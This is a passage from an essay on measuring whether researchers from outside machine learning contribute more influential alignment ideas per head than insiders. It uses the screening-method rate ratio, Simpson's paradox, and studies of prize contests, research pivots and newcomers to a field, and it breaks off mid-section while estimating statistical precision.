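Only two shares are needed to make the same correction for alignment. Let *s* be the outsiders' share of influential ideas and *p* their share of researchers, which is the base rate. If the field has *K* influential ideas and *N* researchers, then:

- Outsiders have had *sK* ideas and number *pN* people, so their per-capita rate is *sK* / *pN*.
- Insiders have had (1 − *s*)*K* ideas and number (1 − *p*)*N* people, so their per-capita rate is (1 − *s*)*K* / (1 − *p*)*N*.

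Dividing the first rate by the second gives the rate ratio, *R*. Both *K* and *N* cancel:

*R* = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] / [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

The numerator is the odds that an idea came from an outsider, and the denominator is the odds that a researcher is one. If the two are equal, *R* is 1 and background makes no difference to the average. Because *N* cancels, *R* doesn't depend on whether the field has 600 technical staff or 1,200, as long as the people missing from the lower count have the same mix of backgrounds as those it includes.

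Epidemiologists have used this formula, which they call the screening method, since 1980 to estimate how well vaccines work. Horváth, Ferenci and colleagues applied it in Hungary in *Real-Time Monitoring of the Effectiveness of Six COVID-19 Vaccines* (2022). There, *s* is the vaccinated share of infected people, *p* is the vaccinated share of the population, and the vaccine's effectiveness is 1 − *R*. In the imaginary place with 60 inhabitants, if we count deaths instead of infections, *s* is 1/2, *p* is 5/6 and *R* is 0.2, so the vaccine prevents 80% of deaths.

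The method appeals to health services with little money because the only information they need about people who stayed well is the share who had the vaccine. Using it in alignment would likewise require only the share of all researchers who were outsiders, without tracing every researcher who never had an influential idea, but nobody has that figure.

### One tally and three conclusions

The next table applies the formula to the historian's list, on which 12 of the 20 ideas came from outsiders. All the numbers are invented, and the field is set at 100 researchers to keep the arithmetic simple.

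| Outsiders' share of researchers | Outsiders | Insiders | Ideas per outsider | Ideas per insider | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 70 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 3.5 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 75% | 75 | 25 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.5 |

If outsiders are 30% of researchers, they have had three and a half times as many influential ideas per head as insiders. If they are 60%, the two groups have had the same number per head, and if they are 75%, outsiders have had half as many. Someone who has seen only the tally can't rule out any of these.

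A rough upper limit on the base rate would make a tally much more useful, even without the exact figure. Outsiders are ahead whenever their share of ideas exceeds their share of researchers, so if they had 12 of 20 ideas, it would be enough to know that they make up less than 60% of the field. But someone has to establish that limit for the same field and period as the list, using the same coding rule.

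Knowing which side of 1 the ratio falls on also leaves its size very uncertain, especially if outsiders are scarce. Lowering their share of researchers from 30% to 20% raises *R* from 3.5 to 6, and lowering it to 10% raises it to 13.5. A funder would probably treat those three results quite differently. (With only 20 ideas, chance alone also leaves a wide margin of error.)

### Two eras

Even a correct headcount can give the wrong answer if it combines periods when the field was very different. Suppose, in another invented example, that alignment has had two eras. In the early era, the field was small and mostly made up of outsiders, and anyone in it had a good chance of producing an influential idea. By the later era, hundreds of insiders had joined, and influential ideas were much rarer per person.

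| Era | Ideas per person | Outsiders | Their ideas | Insiders | Their ideas | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Late | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | 400 | 8 | 1 |
| Both together | | 140 | 10 | 410 | 10 | 2.9 |

Within each era, outsiders and insiders are equally productive. Over both eras, each group produced ten ideas, but there are 140 outsiders and 410 insiders, so outsiders appear almost three times as productive. This difference arises because about 29% of the outsiders worked in the era when ideas came easily, compared with 2% of the insiders.

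A historian with only a current headcount would make a larger error. Outsiders make up 20% of researchers in the late era and have half of all the ideas, which gives an *R* of 4. Using only the current headcount would be tempting in alignment, because the figures for earlier years are much worse than the current ones.

This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which splitting a population into groups makes a pattern appear, disappear or reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) illustrates the version in the table with people who sleep in their clothes. They are more likely to wake up with a headache, but the link disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before. Combining two eras can produce a false difference in this way only if the outsiders' share of the field and the ease of having an influential idea both change between them. If outsiders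 had made up 80% of researchers in both eras, the combined ratio would have been 1.

A full reversal is possible too. Early in the pandemic, the share of COVID-19 patients who died was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. The same effect would occur in alignment if insiders had three ideas in the early era and 12 in the late one, with everything else as before. Insiders would then have one and a half times as many ideas per person as outsiders in both eras (0.3 against 0.2, and 0.03 against 0.02). But outsiders would still be ahead across the two eras combined, with 0.071 ideas per person against 0.037.

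Such reversals are rare in tables of random numbers, appearing in 3% or less of them in simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But milder distortions can arise from much less lopsided figures, and there are good reasons to expect them in alignment. Being the first to name a problem is easier when few people have looked for problems, and an idea from 2010 has had longer to become influential than one from 2025. The field's mix of backgrounds has probably changed too, since *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes a shift from philosophy towards experiment.

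Epidemiologists take the same danger seriously. Horváth and colleagues published no estimates for the first months of 2021, when Hungary was vaccinating so fast that the vaccinated share of the population changed from week to week. Perumal, Schönfeld and Wichmann (2024), at Germany's public health institute, split their results by age group and four-week interval in *Application of the screening method for estimating COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness*.

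Splitting the data leaves few cases in each group, a problem the German team also had. Very few children became seriously ill, so some intervals contained a single case, and the estimate changed greatly depending on whether that child had received the vaccine. A historian who divides 20 ideas among four periods and three subfields has fewer than two ideas per group on average. A list of this length can probably support two or three broad periods at most.

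### Counting years instead of people

A headcount also gives the same weight to someone who has worked on alignment for years and someone who has just started. Suppose ten outsiders have each worked for ten years and 50 insiders for two years, and that everyone has one influential idea per 20 years of work. Each group has put in 100 researcher-years and had five influential ideas. Outsiders have five times as many ideas per person (0.5 compared with 0.1), even though both groups have the same number per researcher-year.

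Counting researcher-years doesn't by itself solve the problem of the two eras. If everyone in the earlier table worked for five years, outsiders would have 700 researcher-years and insiders 2,050, and the combined ratio would still be 2.9. The historian has to count researcher-years separately for each era and compare outsiders with insiders within that era.

The count of researchers should probably also be taken from a little before the ideas appeared. Horváth and colleagues compared each week's infections with the vaccinated share of the population two weeks earlier, because the vaccine takes about that long to work. A new alignment researcher needs much longer than that to have an idea, publish it and see others take it up. If many insiders have arrived recently, counting their first months in full makes them look less productive than they will turn out to be. Nobody knows the right lag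 for alignment, so it would be sensible to try one, two and three years and see how much the result changes.

### Subfields

Differences between subfields can mislead in the same way as differences between eras. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new theoretical subfield has 30 outsiders and 10 insiders, and each person has a 0.3 chance of producing an influential idea. A crowded experimental subfield has 20 outsiders and 140 insiders, and each person has a 0.05 chance. On average, outsiders produce nine influential ideas in the first subfield and one in the second, while insiders produce three and seven. Each group produces ten in total, but there are 50 outsiders and 150 insiders, so *R* is 3 for the whole field even though it is 1 within each subfield.

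The case for comparing researchers within subfields is less clear than the case for comparing them within years, because training can't affect the year but may well affect what people choose to work on. John Wentworth argues for recruiting physicists partly on the grounds that they can see where to begin on hard problems that other people avoid. If he is right and those problems are more fruitful, the choice of subfield is part of what physicists contribute, and comparing them only with others in their subfield would hide it. But physicists may cluster in theory because their friends work there or because theorists are readier to hire them, in which case the comparison within subfields is fairer. A careful study would report both ratios and try to find out why people chose their subfields.

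### What goes on the list

One problem with the historian's list of ideas is that it depends on who draws it up. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, a post by someone who had worked at OpenAI, contains an informal tally of this kind. It groups people by affiliation, not training, and uses "EA safety" to mean most company safety teams and the other organisations close to effective altruism. The writer claims that nearly all the people producing new and important concepts about advanced AI are outside EA safety or only loosely attached to it, although most of the money and jobs are inside. The examples include several people who analyse language models in terms of the personas they adopt, and MIRI's former agent foundations team, which studied idealised agents mathematically.

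This is better than a bare tally because it includes a rough denominator. If most of the jobs are inside the field and most of the new concepts come from outside it, outsiders would seem to produce concepts at a much higher rate than insiders. But jobs are a poor measure of the number of outsiders, since many of them think and write about AI without being paid. For every writer on the list, there may be dozens of others who posted theories about language models that nobody took up.

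One commenter also rejected part of the numerator, doubting that the work on personas had produced anything of value and calling it "unfalsifiable just so stories". Another thought it had helped guide research on how language models generalise from their training. Disagreements like this can change the result considerably. Suppose four of the historian's 12 outsider ideas are about personas, and a second historian excludes them. That leaves outsiders with eight of 16 ideas. If outsiders are 60% of researchers, *R* drops from 1 to 0.67.

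The definition of "influential" can also favour one group. Perumal and colleagues faced two similar problems. Once milder variants of the virus were circulating, many German hospital patients who tested positive had been admitted for something else. Counting them made the vaccine look less effective than it was, so the team counted only people admitted because of COVID-19. Vaccinated people were also more likely to get tested, so the authorities heard about a larger share of their mild infections, and the team eventually stopped reporting results for mild illness.

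Alignment may have its own version of the testing problem. Independent researchers tend to post their ideas in public, while staff at an AI company may improve a training method and tell only their colleagues. If most of those staff are insiders, a list drawn from public writing will miss more of the insiders' ideas than the outsiders'. A list based on citations at machine-learning conferences would probably miss more of the outsiders' ideas.

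The historian must also choose how to credit ideas from papers with several authors. Suppose that four of the 12 outsider ideas each come from a paper by one outsider and three insiders, and that the historian credited them to outsiders because the outsider's name came first. If each author gets a quarter of the credit, outsiders have nine ideas and insiders 11. With outsiders at 30% of researchers, *R* falls from 3.5 to 1.9. Equal shares are easy to apply and keep the total at 20, but they ignore how much each author contributed.

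One person may also have several of the ideas. If a single outsider had five of the outsiders' 12 ideas, and each of the other 15 ideas came from a different person, then eight outsiders and eight insiders have had at least one. Counting people instead of ideas lowers *R* from 3.5 to 2.3. The higher figure fairly describes what outsiders have produced as a group, but the lower one is more useful to a newcomer, because it compares the chances of having any influential idea, and few newcomers should expect to have five.

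### Leech's estimate for academia

In 2020 Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, made an unusual attempt to combine headcount with productivity in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Supporters of effective altruism often argued that AI safety deserved more effort because so few people worked on it, and one estimate from 2017 put the number below 100. Leech thought these figures omitted academics whose work helped AI safety but wasn't labelled as such. He compared "EA safety" (dedicated organisations and independent researchers) with academic computer scientists working on AI. This comparison separates people who work on alignment deliberately from people who may contribute to it by accident, and many of the academics would be insiders by training.

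Leech put the number of these academics at 84,000 to 103,000 and then estimated what fraction of their work was relevant. Some academics work directly on the safety of present systems, and part of what they learn should carry over to much more advanced ones. Others work on making AI more capable, but part of that work overlaps with present-day safety. Robustness is an example, since a system that random noise can break is both unsafe and not very good. His formula is:

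relevant fraction = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

*C* and *S* are the fractions of AI work that go to capabilities and to present-day safety. *CS* is the fraction of capabilities work that overlaps with present-day safety, and *SL* is the fraction of present-day safety work that carries over to advanced systems.

If *C* is 90%, *S* is 2%, *CS* is 5% and *SL* is 10%, all invented inputs, the relevant fraction is 0.65%, or 585 of 90,000 academics. Leech also assumed that adjacent academic work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, which makes the 585 equivalent to 117 dedicated researchers. A round-up of the field's publications in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, so on these inputs academia would contribute about as much as the whole dedicated field. Leech himself concluded that the academic contribution is at least of the same order. He was confident that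 it was notable but had little confidence in the particular estimates, and he warned that intellectual impact does not grow in proportion to the number of people.

The model correctly multiplies the number of people by their productivity instead of treating one as a stand-in for the other. But applying the 80% discount means assuming that the academics' rate ratio is 0.2, so the result can't be evidence about how productive they are.

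One commenter proposed deriving the discount from the share of work instead. He guessed that the dedicated researchers had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value, and said this implied a discount much larger than 80%. On the invented inputs above, if the 110 dedicated researchers produced 70% of the value, the average academic would be about 8% as productive as the average dedicated researcher, a discount of 92%. This calculation uses the same rate-ratio formula, with dedicated researchers as one group and academics as the other. His method is better if someone can measure that share of the work, but his 70% was also a guess.

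Leech agreed that value would be a better measure than headcount and asked whether anyone knew of a review of contributions to alignment. He later wrote that the model could be extremely useful if somebody replaced the headcount with "any proxy of productivity on the real problem". He had listed some academic work, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's goals from their behaviour. The same commenter counted nine items from two decades of academia and noticed that Leech rated two pieces of dedicated work from a single year as more significant than any of them. Leech replied that he had just happened across the nine, which is how most tallies get made.

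Much of the disagreement was about whether research helps if its authors have other aims. The commenter with the 70% guess thought alignment needed focused attention. Another commenter thought a different motive might reduce the value of a piece of research by as little as 10% or as much as 98%. If those figures replace Leech's discount, the 585 academics are worth either 527 dedicated researchers or 12. The headcount is the same in both cases, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the productivity figure.

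Other commenters questioned what the model adds up. One argued that most mainstream AI research advances capabilities at least as much as safety, so some of it may do harm, which a count of useful ideas doesn't subtract. Another distinguished general improvements to a field from work on a specific problem inside it. He suggested that general work may have helped alignment a lot in the past, but that each further addition will help less unless alignment becomes a focus of AI research. If so, a group's next contribution could be much smaller than its past one.

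### The best case for tallies

A count of influential ideas can still refute an absolute claim. If someone insists that nobody without machine-learning training can contribute to alignment, one influential idea from a philosopher proves them wrong, even if we don't know how many philosophers have tried. This is useful because people who control jobs and grants may believe something close to that claim. But 11 more examples add little to the first, and the refutation holds whether one philosopher in five succeeds or one in 5,000, so a fellowship director who already accepts applications from philosophers learns very little from it.

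A stronger defence is that dividing the number of ideas by the number of people misses how teams work. Suppose four engineers can't find a good way to measure whether a model is honest. A philosopher joins them, points out that they have confused two meanings of "honest", and the five soon have an influential result. If the historian splits the credit equally, the philosopher gets a fifth of an idea, although the engineers were stuck without her. A commenter on Leech's post made a related point about whole subareas. If making AI safe requires solving two problems, progress on one can't make up for neglect of the other, so a skill that only a few people have may be worth much more than you would guess from how many papers they write.

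Per-capita rates do have this weakness, but so do tallies. The historian who made the list also has to decide how much of the honesty result to credit to philosophy, when the engineers were just as necessary as the philosopher. The list also includes only teams that succeeded, so any teams that took on a philosopher and failed are missing from it. Finding out what philosophers add would require comparing similar teams with and without one, including those that failed.

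The best objection to per-capita rates is that they are averages, while a funder has to decide about the next person. Suppose 20 physicists have joined the field. The first five found problems that suited their training and had four influential ideas between them, and the next 15 had one. Meanwhile, 100 machine-learning specialists have had 15 influential ideas, with the most recent recruits averaging about 0.1 each. Physicists have averaged 0.25 ideas and the specialists 0.15, a rate ratio of 1.7. But if the next recruits do about as well as the latest ones, another physicist will add about 0.07 ideas and another machine-learning specialist about 0.1, so the funder should choose the specialist.

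The average can also understate what the next person would add. If the field has plenty of engineers and a backlog of questions that only a logician could answer, the next logician may add far more than the average one did. Unequal admission standards make this even harder to judge.

So even an accurate rate ratio would only be a starting point for a funder. A tally is even less useful, since it gives most weight to whoever has had the most ideas in the past and doesn't separate the first five physicists from the last 15. A funder would learn more from how the most recent recruits from each background are doing, though few of them will have been in the field long enough to have influenced anyone.

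## What have other sciences found by counting everyone who tried?

Nobody has counted everyone who has tried alignment research, but people who study how science works have compared outsiders with insiders in other fields. Three of their studies use different denominators and seem to disagree. In prize contests, entrants whose expertise was further from the problem's field won slightly more often. Across science as a whole, papers far from their authors' earlier work did much worse. In biomedicine, outsiders did well in small fields whose leading scientist had died. Each study defines "outsider" differently, and none defines it by training in machine learning.

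### Problems that companies couldn't solve

InnoCentive, a website launched in 2001, let companies offer cash prizes for solutions to research problems, most of which their own scientists had failed to solve. Anyone could enter, and the companies judged solutions without knowing who had sent them. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 of these problems, which went out to as many as 80,000 registered scientists. The companies declared 49 of the problems solved.

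InnoCentive also had records of the people who didn't win. (The shares of women rely partly on software that guesses sex from names.)

| Stage | People | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Opened at least one problem | 14,659 | 15.6% |
| Submitted a solution | 993 | 11.4% |
| Won a prize | 59 | 15.3% |

About one in 17 of the people who submitted something won, but only one in 248 of those who had looked at a problem.

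Jeppesen and Lakhani measured distance by asking submitters whether the problem lay inside their field of expertise (scored 1), at its boundary (4) or outside it (7). The 320 people who answered in full averaged 2.9, so the typical entrant worked on a problem fairly close to their own field. Each step outwards raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, in a statistical model that also allowed for the hours people spent, their familiarity with the problem and their decision to submit.

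The result favors outsiders, but it is fragile. Its statistical significance is borderline, and it weakened when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out entries by teams. Without the model's adjustments, the correlation between distance and winning was only 0.09. People also rated their distance after the contest, when winners may have liked to remember the problem as far from their own field.

About 13,700 other people opened a problem but submitted nothing, and nobody asked them how far they were from its field. People whose listed interests matched the problem's discipline were more likely to submit, so outsiders probably dropped out more often. The outsiders who did submit may have had unusually good reasons to think they could win. This self-selection can make a group look better, just as a fellowship's admissions can. Jeppesen and Lakhani give a similar warning, and suspect that success would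 fall again among people so distant from the field that they never entered.

The figures for women show how much the choice of stage can matter. Jeppesen and Lakhani treat women as social outsiders because science has often kept them out of central positions. Women won 1.4 times as often as men among people who submitted solutions, but among everyone who opened a problem the ratio was 0.97, which is practically no difference. Only nine winners were women, so neither ratio is precise, but someone who had only the submissions would probably have concluded that women were better at solving the problems.

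The problems had also been selected before they were posted. Suppose a company's chemists solve 90 of its 100 chemistry problems and it posts the other ten on a website, where physicists solve two and outside chemists solve one. Physicists have solved twice as many of the posted problems as chemists, although chemists have solved 91 of the 93 problems that anyone has solved. A contest for leftover problems can show that outsiders are worth asking once insiders are stuck, but not that outsiders would have done better from the start.

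One posted problem came from a laboratory that couldn't tell whether an abnormality seen in its research was a sign of toxicity. Specialists inside and outside the company had failed to explain it. A protein crystallographer, who didn't normally work on toxicology, solved it with methods common in her own field. Adapting existing methods seems to have been common among winners, since about 72% built at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed.

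### Papers that stray from their authors' earlier work

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported much worse news for people who change direction. It analysed 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015, along with 1.7 million US patents.

They call a change of direction a pivot, and measure its size by comparing the journals a paper cites with those its author cited over the previous three years. Pivots range from 0, when the journals and their proportions are the same, to 1, when there are no journals in common. If a physicist's recent papers took half their references from journal A and half from journal B, a new paper that takes half from A and half from C has a pivot of 0.5. For a paper with several authors, they average the authors' pivots.

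A paper counts as a hit if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Moving from one of the researchers' 22 broad fields to a new one typically raises the pivot from about 0.5 to 0.7 and goes with a 40% lower chance of a hit. Papers with the smallest pivots receive about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, and papers with the largest receive about 55% fewer. When the researchers divided science into 153 narrower fields, larger pivots went with fewer hits in 143 of them.

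Weaker researchers may simply change direction more often. To test this, Hill and colleagues used retractions, because when a journal withdraws a paper, people who relied on it have a reason to change direction however well their own careers are going. The study followed about 18,500 people who had cited a retracted paper at least twice but hadn't written it. It compared each person's later work with their earlier work, and with that of similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected researchers made larger pivots and had fewer hits.

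This is the study's best evidence that moving itself lowers a researcher's impact. It isn't conclusive, because a retraction can also do harm in other ways, for example by casting doubt on later work on the old subject.

Hill and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The penalty appeared among younger and older researchers, in large and small teams, with and without new co-authors, and with and without a grant. It was about the same whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition of unusual papers doesn't seem to explain it. Papers with large pivots tended to cite unusual combinations of journals, which is one sign of novelty, but they lacked the grounding in familiar combinations that highly cited papers usually have.

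The main data still leave out many failures. They cover published work by researchers with at least five papers, so a scientist who spent two years on a new field and published nothing there is missing. The researchers partly filled this gap with 1.07 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online before a journal accepts them. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots were later published, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest. Counting the unpublished ones as misses lowers the hit rate for the largest pivots by a further third. (The paper's supplement puts the reduction at two-thirds, which looks like a slip.)

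Hill and colleagues count papers, and someone who is an outsider by their measure doesn't remain one for long. A physicist's first alignment paper would be a large pivot. If she then wrote only about alignment for three years, her next alignment paper would probably be a small pivot, even though she would still be an outsider by highest degree. A machine-learning specialist who moves from image recognition to alignment also pivots. So the penalty mostly measures the disadvantage of being new to a topic, which insiders can also face, and we can learn little from it about how outsiders do once they have settled in.

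The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research, published a review of an earlier version of the study. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the evaluator praises the data and the breadth of the work but thinks the researchers under-explored the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also thinks that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the penalty, and questions why the study used journals to measure distance when fields were available.

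The published supplement addresses the last point, since the penalty remains when the researchers use fields, but it only partly addresses timing. Counting citations for ten years allows time for a slow paper to catch on, but it doesn't capture the value of a pivot that fails at first and makes the author's next project possible.

*Nature*, which published the study, argued in an editorial that science should encourage people to explore new fields, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. This is reasonable if the penalty comes partly from how established researchers treat newcomers. Citations reflect both a paper's quality and how its field receives it, and the pivot data can't easily separate the two.

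### Fields that opened after a death

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how much room established scientists leave for newcomers. It identifies 452 leading biomedical scientists who died while still active in research and tracks what happened next in their subfields.

The subfields were small, averaging about 76 papers each when their leading scientist died. The researchers defined 3,076 of them using software that groups papers by content, and compared them with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientist had not died. Relative to the comparison group, the dead scientist's former co-authors published 21% less, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The increase came largely from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though they weren't necessarily new to science.

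Scientists who had never worked with the star published 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations, while the number of their papers in the bottom quarter barely changed. These newcomers worked on the subfield's mainstream questions, but the growth came from papers that cited none of the subfield's literature.

This result measures barriers to entry rather than whether outsiders are more talented than the people they replaced. More outsiders came in after the star died, though they were no cleverer than before. Azoulay and colleagues also found that the newcomers' total output didn't rise, so they were writing these papers instead of papers on other subjects. The study doesn't count the people who thought about entering or who tried and failed, so it can't give a rate per person.

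Suppose outsiders publish 100 papers in a subfield, and four are hits. After the star dies, they publish 150, and six are hits. Outsiders now have 50% more hits, but their hit rate is still 4%, and insiders could have had a rate of 6% all along.

In the real data, the papers also improved. A paper by someone who had never worked with the star became about a quarter more likely to reach the top 1%. That could still be due to who chose to enter, because the scientists with the most to offer may have been the ones who were waiting to.

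The stars had seldom been in a position to block newcomers directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on a panel that awarded federal grants, and another three edited journals. The growth was larger where the star had been especially eminent, so Azoulay and colleagues suspect that newcomers were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. In the most eminent stars' subfields, the growth disappeared where more of the star's co-authors sat on grant panels. These last comparisons are only correlations, but they suggest that a field can stay closed to newcomers after its leader dies.

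### How all three can be right

| Study | Who is an outsider | What is counted | Which failures are included | Result for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize contests | Someone who rates the problem as outside their expertise | People who submitted a solution | Losing entries, but not people who looked and left | Slightly more likely to win |
| Pivots | An author who cites different journals from before | Papers | Little-cited papers and some unpublished preprints | Much less likely to have a hit |
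| Deaths of stars | Someone with little or no earlier work in the subfield | Papers per subfield, before and after the death | Little-cited papers only | More papers, especially highly cited ones |

The same work can count as distant in one study and close in another. The crystallographer was far from toxicology, but if she had written a paper on her solution and cited her usual journals, Hill and colleagues would have recorded a small pivot. The newcomers in biomedicine also drew on literature from outside the subfield, and some of it was presumably their own.

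So perhaps outsiders do well when they bring familiar tools to a new problem, and badly when they also have to learn new tools. None of the three studies tests this directly, but it would fit all of them. It also fits John Wentworth's point about borrowing familiar tools.

Contest entrants also had an unusual amount of choice. They could read a two- or three-page statement that set out the criteria for success, then drop out without penalty, as 93% of them did. A researcher who moves to a new field may need a year to find out whether the move was a good idea, and will probably want to publish something either way. Some of the people in the pivot study hadn't wanted to move.

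### What alignment shares with each

Parts of alignment resemble a prize contest. A mathematician can read a precisely stated conjecture, see whether any familiar technique applies, and leave if none does. But a contest needs a clear test of success, and much of alignment doesn't have one yet. The contest result therefore applies, at most, to problems that someone has already defined, and defining them may be harder than solving them.

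Experimental alignment work looks more like the pivot study because it relies so heavily on machine-learning tools. A machine-learning specialist who moves into it changes the question but keeps the tools, while a biologist usually has to change both. I therefore expect outsiders to start at a disadvantage there, as the first PIBBSS fellows seem to have done.

But alignment is young, and nearly everyone in it came from another field. The closest case in the pivot data is COVID-19, a new subject that researchers from many fields took up at once in 2020. COVID papers with large pivots still did worse overall, judged by the journals that accepted them because citations hadn't had time to build up. The pattern was less consistent, though, with larger pivots going with lower impact in about 60% of fields for COVID papers, compared with 90% for other papers that year. This may mean that newcomers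 are at less of a disadvantage when nobody is established, although some fields had so few COVID papers that their results could easily be due to chance.

Nobody could apply the pivot measure to alignment without changing it. Of the ten fields that showed no penalty, the three largest were small branches of computer science. Hill and colleagues point out that computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and that databases treat each year's conference as a new journal, so authors can appear to have pivoted when they haven't. Machine learning researchers also publish mainly at conferences, and alignment researchers cite forum posts, which don't belong to any journal.

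Barriers to entry probably differ between areas of alignment research. Azoulay and colleagues expect newcomers to enter more easily where people work alone or in small groups, and insiders to keep control where research needs expensive, specialised equipment. A theorist can work with a notebook and post the results on LessWrong. Studying the internals of the newest models requires access to them and a lot of computing power, both of which a few companies largely control. If outsiders have contributed little to that work, a lack of access might explain it as well as a lack of ability would.

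Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping can help a field early on, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on each other's work. That may be true of alignment too, but the field has so few settled methods that gatekeeping could also protect the wrong ones.

The three studies can't supply alignment's rate ratio, because they use different definitions of an outsider and mostly follow scientists who moved between sciences. Nearly two-thirds of the contest entrants who answered the survey had doctorates, and the newcomers that Azoulay and colleagues could identify were other biomedical researchers. A philosopher who takes up alignment has moved much further from their original field than a biologist who changes subfield. If success falls off at great distances, as Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect, even their mildly encouraging result may not apply to the philosopher.

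## How could the missing rates be measured, and how precisely?

A fairly small study could estimate *R*, alignment's rate ratio. Looking up what a few hundred researchers studied would measure the outsiders' share of researchers quite well. The outsiders' share of influential ideas is harder to measure, because such ideas are scarce.

### Sampling 200 researchers

The study should first define its population. One workable choice is everyone who spent at least half their working time on technical alignment for six months or more between 2015 and 2025. This includes people who have since left the field and excludes people who wrote a single paper on the side.

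No list of alignment researchers exists, but two partial lists would cover most of them. The first would come from the team pages of the 67 active technical organisations counted in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Those pages and their archived versions would name many present and past staff. The second, a list of authors, would add people who work alone or at universities. It could start with the conference papers in *Mind the Gap!*, whose filtered data Roytburg and Miller promised to release, but it would also need authors from the Alignment Forum, because many outsiders do not publish at conferences. Fellowship cohorts would add people who left the field before publishing anything.

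Some people will be on both lists, so the study has to merge the lists to avoid giving those people two chances of selection. The overlap can also be used to estimate how many people both lists miss. Suppose the organisations yield 600 names and the author list 400, with 300 names on both. The author list then includes half of the staff. If it includes half of everybody in the field, the population is 800, and 100 people are on neither list. That estimate is probably too low, since people without a job in the field may publish less.

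The study then draws names at random until it has 200 people who fit the definition. It should look up their backgrounds instead of sending a questionnaire, because a random sample is little help if the few who reply are unusual. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) also had no ready list for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, so they built one of 165,226 authors from papers in an online repository. They emailed 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, and sent two reminders. About 7.6% started the survey and 5.3% finished it.

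Using CVs as data is an established method. *Curriculum vitae method in science policy and research evaluation* (Cañibano and Bozeman, 2009) reviews studies that used them to trace careers and to map what groups of scientists can do collectively. In a study of alignment researchers, two coders would separately record each person's degrees, jobs and dates. They would then classify everyone twice, by highest degree and by last job before alignment, and the study would report a separate *R* for each classification.

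The coders need detailed written guidance, as *Applying inter-rater reliability to improve consistency in classifying PhD career outcomes* (2020) shows. Its coders classified the jobs of PhD graduates from three American universities, starting with 572 records. They discussed the categories that had caused the most disagreement, rewrote their guidance and tried again on 219 new records. They aimed for 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They still disagreed about how to classify university faculty. In alignment, the hard cases will be people such as computational neuroscientists, and the guidance should specify how to classify them before the coding starts.

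Some people will have left no public trace of what they studied. If the coders find backgrounds for 180 of the 200, and 54 of those are outsiders, the share among the 180 is 30%. The share in the full sample could be from 27%, if none of the other 20 are outsiders, to 37%, if all of them are. The study should publish that range, especially since people who tried alignment for a year and left are probably the hardest to trace.

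With start and end dates, the study can count researcher-years within each period. The periods need to be short because technical staff grow by 21% a year in McAleese's model, and at that rate the field doubles in under four years.

The list of influential contributions has to be fixed before any of this. Otherwise, someone who notices that philosophers are doing badly may add another philosopher's idea to the list. The usual safeguard is preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. For example, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, registered a plan to draw at least 30 alignment papers at random from four subfields and have two people code how each reports its evidence.

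A panel could choose the list from an existing review. *Methodology* describes how a team sifted more than 3,000 links and kept 700 to 800 for its 2025 survey of technical AI safety. Earlier editions had about 300 links in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The surveys are decent raw material, but the team admits that they mostly capture work that can already be written up as a paper, and warns that leaving a paper out is not strong evidence against it. Ideas from before 2023 would need another source.

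The contributors' CVs should go to the same coders, mixed in with the sample, so that nobody applies different standards to famous people. A list of 75 contributions with three authors each would add at most 225 people, for a total of up to 425. At 15 minutes per CV, each coder would need about three weeks. The coding would cost far less than £50,000, the usual minimum grant from the UK's Alignment Project.

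### Why the ideas limit the precision

Suppose outsiders make up 30% of 600 researchers and the study samples 200. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) × √(400 / 599) ≈ 2.6 percentage points

The first square root is the usual standard error of a share. The second reduces that error because the sample contains a third of the population. About 95% of sample estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, so the study would measure the share to within about 5 percentage points.

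Influential ideas involve luck too. If outsiders have had 12, the same people could easily have had 9 or 15 had things gone slightly differently. A count of *K* independent events typically varies by about √*K*, or by 1/√*K* as a proportion of the count. *R* compares two such counts, and it is easiest to work with its natural logarithm, ln *R*, because logarithms turn division into subtraction. If *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the two groups' counts of ideas, then:

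standard error of ln *R* ≈ √(1/*K*₁ + 1/*K*₂)

For the historian's list, with 12 ideas from outsiders and 8 from insiders, the standard error of the logarithm of *R* is 0.46. Multiplying by 1.96 and undoing the logarithm gives a factor of about 2.4. The 95% range for *R* therefore runs from the estimate divided by 2.4 to the estimate multiplied by 2.4. If outsiders are 30% of researchers, the estimate is 3.5, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 8.6.

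That range assumes that the historian knows the base rate exactly. The next table adds the error from sampling researchers.

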